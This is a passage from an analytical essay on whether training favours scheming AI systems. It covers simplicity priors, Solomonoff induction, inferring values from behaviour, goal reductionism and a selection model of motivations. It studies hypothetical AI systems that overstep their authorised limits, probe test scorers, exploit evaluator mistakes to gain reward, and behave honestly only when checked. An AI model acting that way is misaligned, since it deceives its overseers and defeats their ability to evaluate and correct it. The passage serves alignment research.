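| Do what the operators intend | 20 bits | 8 bits |

With these invented numbers, language A favours the coins by 1,024 to 1 and language B favours the operators' intentions by the same odds, even though the goals and the training data are the same in both cases.

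A theorem limits this effect. A goal's shortest descriptions in any two languages that can express every program differ in length by at most a constant, because a description in one language can begin with a translator from the other. But if the translators take 1,000 bits each, the theorem guarantees that the same goal is shorter in both languages only when the goals' lengths differ by more than 2,000 bits. More training data will not decide between the goals either, as long as both fit all of it.

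Belrose and Pope argue that if we choose a language that gives short descriptions to the outcomes training is likely to produce, then "simple" just means "likely". We would have to know what networks tend to learn before we could say which goals are simple. Carlsmith agrees that simplicity arguments are often ambiguous. He also finds them weak because the extra reasoning that scheming requires seems to him more important than the bits a schemer saves by having a simpler goal.

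For a pre-trained model, it is natural to measure description length in terms of the model's own representations. A model that has read a lot about people may already represent what a given person wants, so a pointer to those wants could be short. This would weaken Hubinger's case, which relies on the pointer being hard to specify. But the model may also represent many long-term goals compactly, so it is unclear whether pre-training favors the pointer or those goals. Lovering and colleagues did measure description lengths using a model's own representations, but for features such as a grammatical context. Nobody has shown that a similar measurement can predict which goal a model will learn.

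### The dispute over Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff induction is the best-known attempt at a universal definition of simplicity. It predicts by combining all possible programs, each with a weight that halves for every additional bit of length. If trained networks approximated Solomonoff induction, arguments about short programs would also apply to them.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that the comparison explains anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in the 1960s that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable method of predicting a sequence of bits, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 50%. The sequence follows a computable rule, but the method never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor escapes this argument only because it is not computable, whereas every real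 network is.

The ideal also leaves the choice of language open. Sterkenburg notes that, for a given sequence, two versions of Solomonoff's prior can assign probabilities that differ by any factor. Any computable learning method also counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction in some language, so saying that networks approximate it rules out nothing about how they generalise. Mingard and colleagues' random networks did favour functions that are simple as measured by a particular compression algorithm. Sterkenburg regards this as an interesting fact about a particular bias and a starting point for asking when that bias suits the data.

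Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend the theory in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, although they accept that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. They ask why anyone who has seen f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 would guess that f(x) = x. If inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, 19^16 functions fit. One of them is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19, which gives f(0) = 9 instead of 0. Experience with earlier problems cannot justify the usual guess, because learning which bias works also requires a bias.

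Ebtekar and colleagues propose that accessibility is what matters. Their ideal learner prefers short programs, but the programs can use everything the learner already has, such as stored data or the weights of a pre-trained model. They prove that, on any sequence of data, this learner's total loss exceeds that of a rival predictor by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the learner lacks. So a rival can do much better only if somebody has already built some of that information into it.

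This is a good response to the problem of language because it makes explicit that simplicity is relative to a starting point. For fine-tuning, the starting point would include the pre-trained weights, which seem to be the source of much of a language model's bias. But the ideal learner is still not computable. Ebtekar and colleagues say the evidence that modern systems resemble it is preliminary, and they leave open whether networks favour short programs in general.

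The guarantee is also less useful for goals than for ordinary prediction, because it limits only the total loss over all the data. If the limit is 20 bits, the learner may still give the true outcome a probability of only one in a million on a single occasion. One such error hardly matters when predicting text, but it matters a great deal if it concerns a system's first chance to act against its operators.

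### Values and mistakes

Even if we knew everything a system does and favoured simple explanations of its behaviour, we could not work out its values from that alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result of this kind in 2018 for machines that try to infer human preferences from behaviour.

Write an agent's behaviour as π = p(R). The reward function R represents what the agent values, and the planner p turns values into actions, including any mistakes. We can observe only π. At least three pairs reproduce it exactly:

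- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that carries out π regardless of the reward function, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always does the worst thing possible, with the first reward function reversed.

Each pair takes only a few more bits to describe than π. No pair that reproduces π can be much shorter than π, because anyone who has the pair can compute π from it. These absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, so simplicity gives us no reason to prefer a sensible account of the agent's values and errors.

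For example, a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may want to reach the right-hand end, or it may want the coin but be bad at noticing coins in unusual places. If both explanations match the agent's behaviour exactly, observing it further won't distinguish them. But they can still lead to different forecasts about its successors. If more training made the agent better at noticing coins without changing its values, an agent that wanted the coin would start collecting it.

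To choose between the explanations, we need an assumption about which mistakes are likely, or evidence from inside the network. Langosco and colleagues had such evidence about the critic, whose estimates of future reward did not noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible.

### Reading goals off behaviour

Belrose and Pope would deny that there is a hidden fact for such methods to find. In their view, which they call goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that different contexts activate, and saying that it has a goal summarises patterns in what it does. They contrast this with a "goal slot" whose contents could be swapped while the rest of the system kept working. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a slot because machinery that could serve any goal wastes capacity on information that the task does not require.

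They add that a system might have an explicit internal objective and still not pursue it in the way we would fear. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible plans. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. If it considers more and more plans, it will find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. It will not start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

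The example shows that the label on an internal component is a poor guide to what the whole system will do. The outcome is still worrying, because patients who need surgery do not get it. The example also relies on a classifier that uses only the features of past plans. A component that modeled why hospitals face lawsuits might give high scores to very different plans.

Under goal reductionism, a practical way to predict a model's behaviour is to find the patterns of goal-directed behaviour in its training data and expect the model to reproduce them. This works well in familiar situations and requires no theory of simplicity. But the training data may contain several patterns that conflict in other situations. For example, "be honest" and "be honest when checked" describe the same training data, so the method gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Belrose and Pope list it as a major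 open question which of these patterns will gain influence in unfamiliar situations. A measure of inductive bias would have to predict this.

Belrose and Pope illustrate their position with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but where nearly all small dark dots in the air are flies, it would do just as well by aiming at dots. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which one the frog is aiming at. They reply that evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. That is a reasonable answer for the frog, but developers have a harder task because they use their systems in situations that training did not contain, some of which arise only because the systems have become more capable.

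Carlsmith also thinks the reductionist view may leave out something real. A person may buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there and have worked out that the ticket will help. If an AI system plans in the same way, its explicit goal helps explain what it does. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if systems have goals only in the reductionist's sense.

### Training as selection among motivations

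*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) takes a more recent approach that starts from what training rewards. It begins with three common predictions about powerful systems. They might come to want reward for its own sake, acquire a mixture of habits that depend on context, or end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three predictions assume that a system with the motivation in question would behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards. The paper generalises this reasoning to say that we should expect motivations that produce behaviour that causes training to select those motivations.

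In a simple model of selection, a small but consistent advantage in reward can overcome a strong initial bias. Suppose one motivation starts with 1% of the influence over a system's behaviour and another starts with 99%. If the first leads to slightly more reward, so that each update multiplies its influence relative to the other by 1.01, the two have equal influence after about 460 updates. If both lead to the same reward, they stay at 1% and 99% however long training continues.

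Predictable mistakes by the evaluators work against honesty, as in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, because reward-seekers and schemers will both exploit them. When the evaluations are all correct, the reward-seeker, the schemer and the honest system can all earn the maximum reward. The outcome then depends on inductive bias, meaning how much influence each motivation had at the start and how easily training can produce it. Mallen and Shlegeris have narrowed down where this bias matters, but predicting the outcome there still requires knowing it.

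A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that very similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results afterwards, depending on the motivation behind it. It also notes that the model omits an important factor, which is how a system's motivations might change when the system reflects on them. Two systems could finish training with the same motivations and later reach different conclusions about what those motivations require.

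In 2026, Anthropic proposed that training selects among personas, the characters that a model learns to imitate from human writing. This fits emergent misalignment quite well, because insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a careful one. It also suggests looking for the initial bias in how often pre-training text depicts each kind of character and what the text associates with it. But human writing depicts many people who are consistently honest and many who are honest only when somebody might check. Both would answer checkable questions correctly, so correct answers to those questions do not show which character a model has learned.

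### What misbehaviour in a test would show

These accounts make different predictions about capable systems, so misbehaviour in tests should help us choose between them. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it does not reliably stay within what its instructions authorise.

This would show that the developer's training can produce a model that oversteps its limits, but not that the model was scheming, or even that it deceived anybody. A model might exceed its authority because it misjudges where the limits are, because training rewarded finishing tasks more consistently than respecting limits, or because it has a long-term goal of its own. A schemer would also have reason to behave well in tests it recognised, so we would expect a model that misbehaves in a test either not to be scheming or to have failed to recognise the test.

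The model's written reasoning might provide more evidence about its motives. Suppose it overstepped its limits mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. That motive would fit Hubinger's schemer less well than one of the predictions that Mallen and Shlegeris discuss, because an interest in the scorer is closer to wanting reward than to pursuing an arbitrary long-term goal.

Even so, a schemer that needed a high score to get through training might also study the scorer. To tell scheming from reward-seeking, researchers would need to see how the model acts when it believes its actions won't affect any score, because a schemer might still gain from misbehaving then, while a reward-seeker would not.
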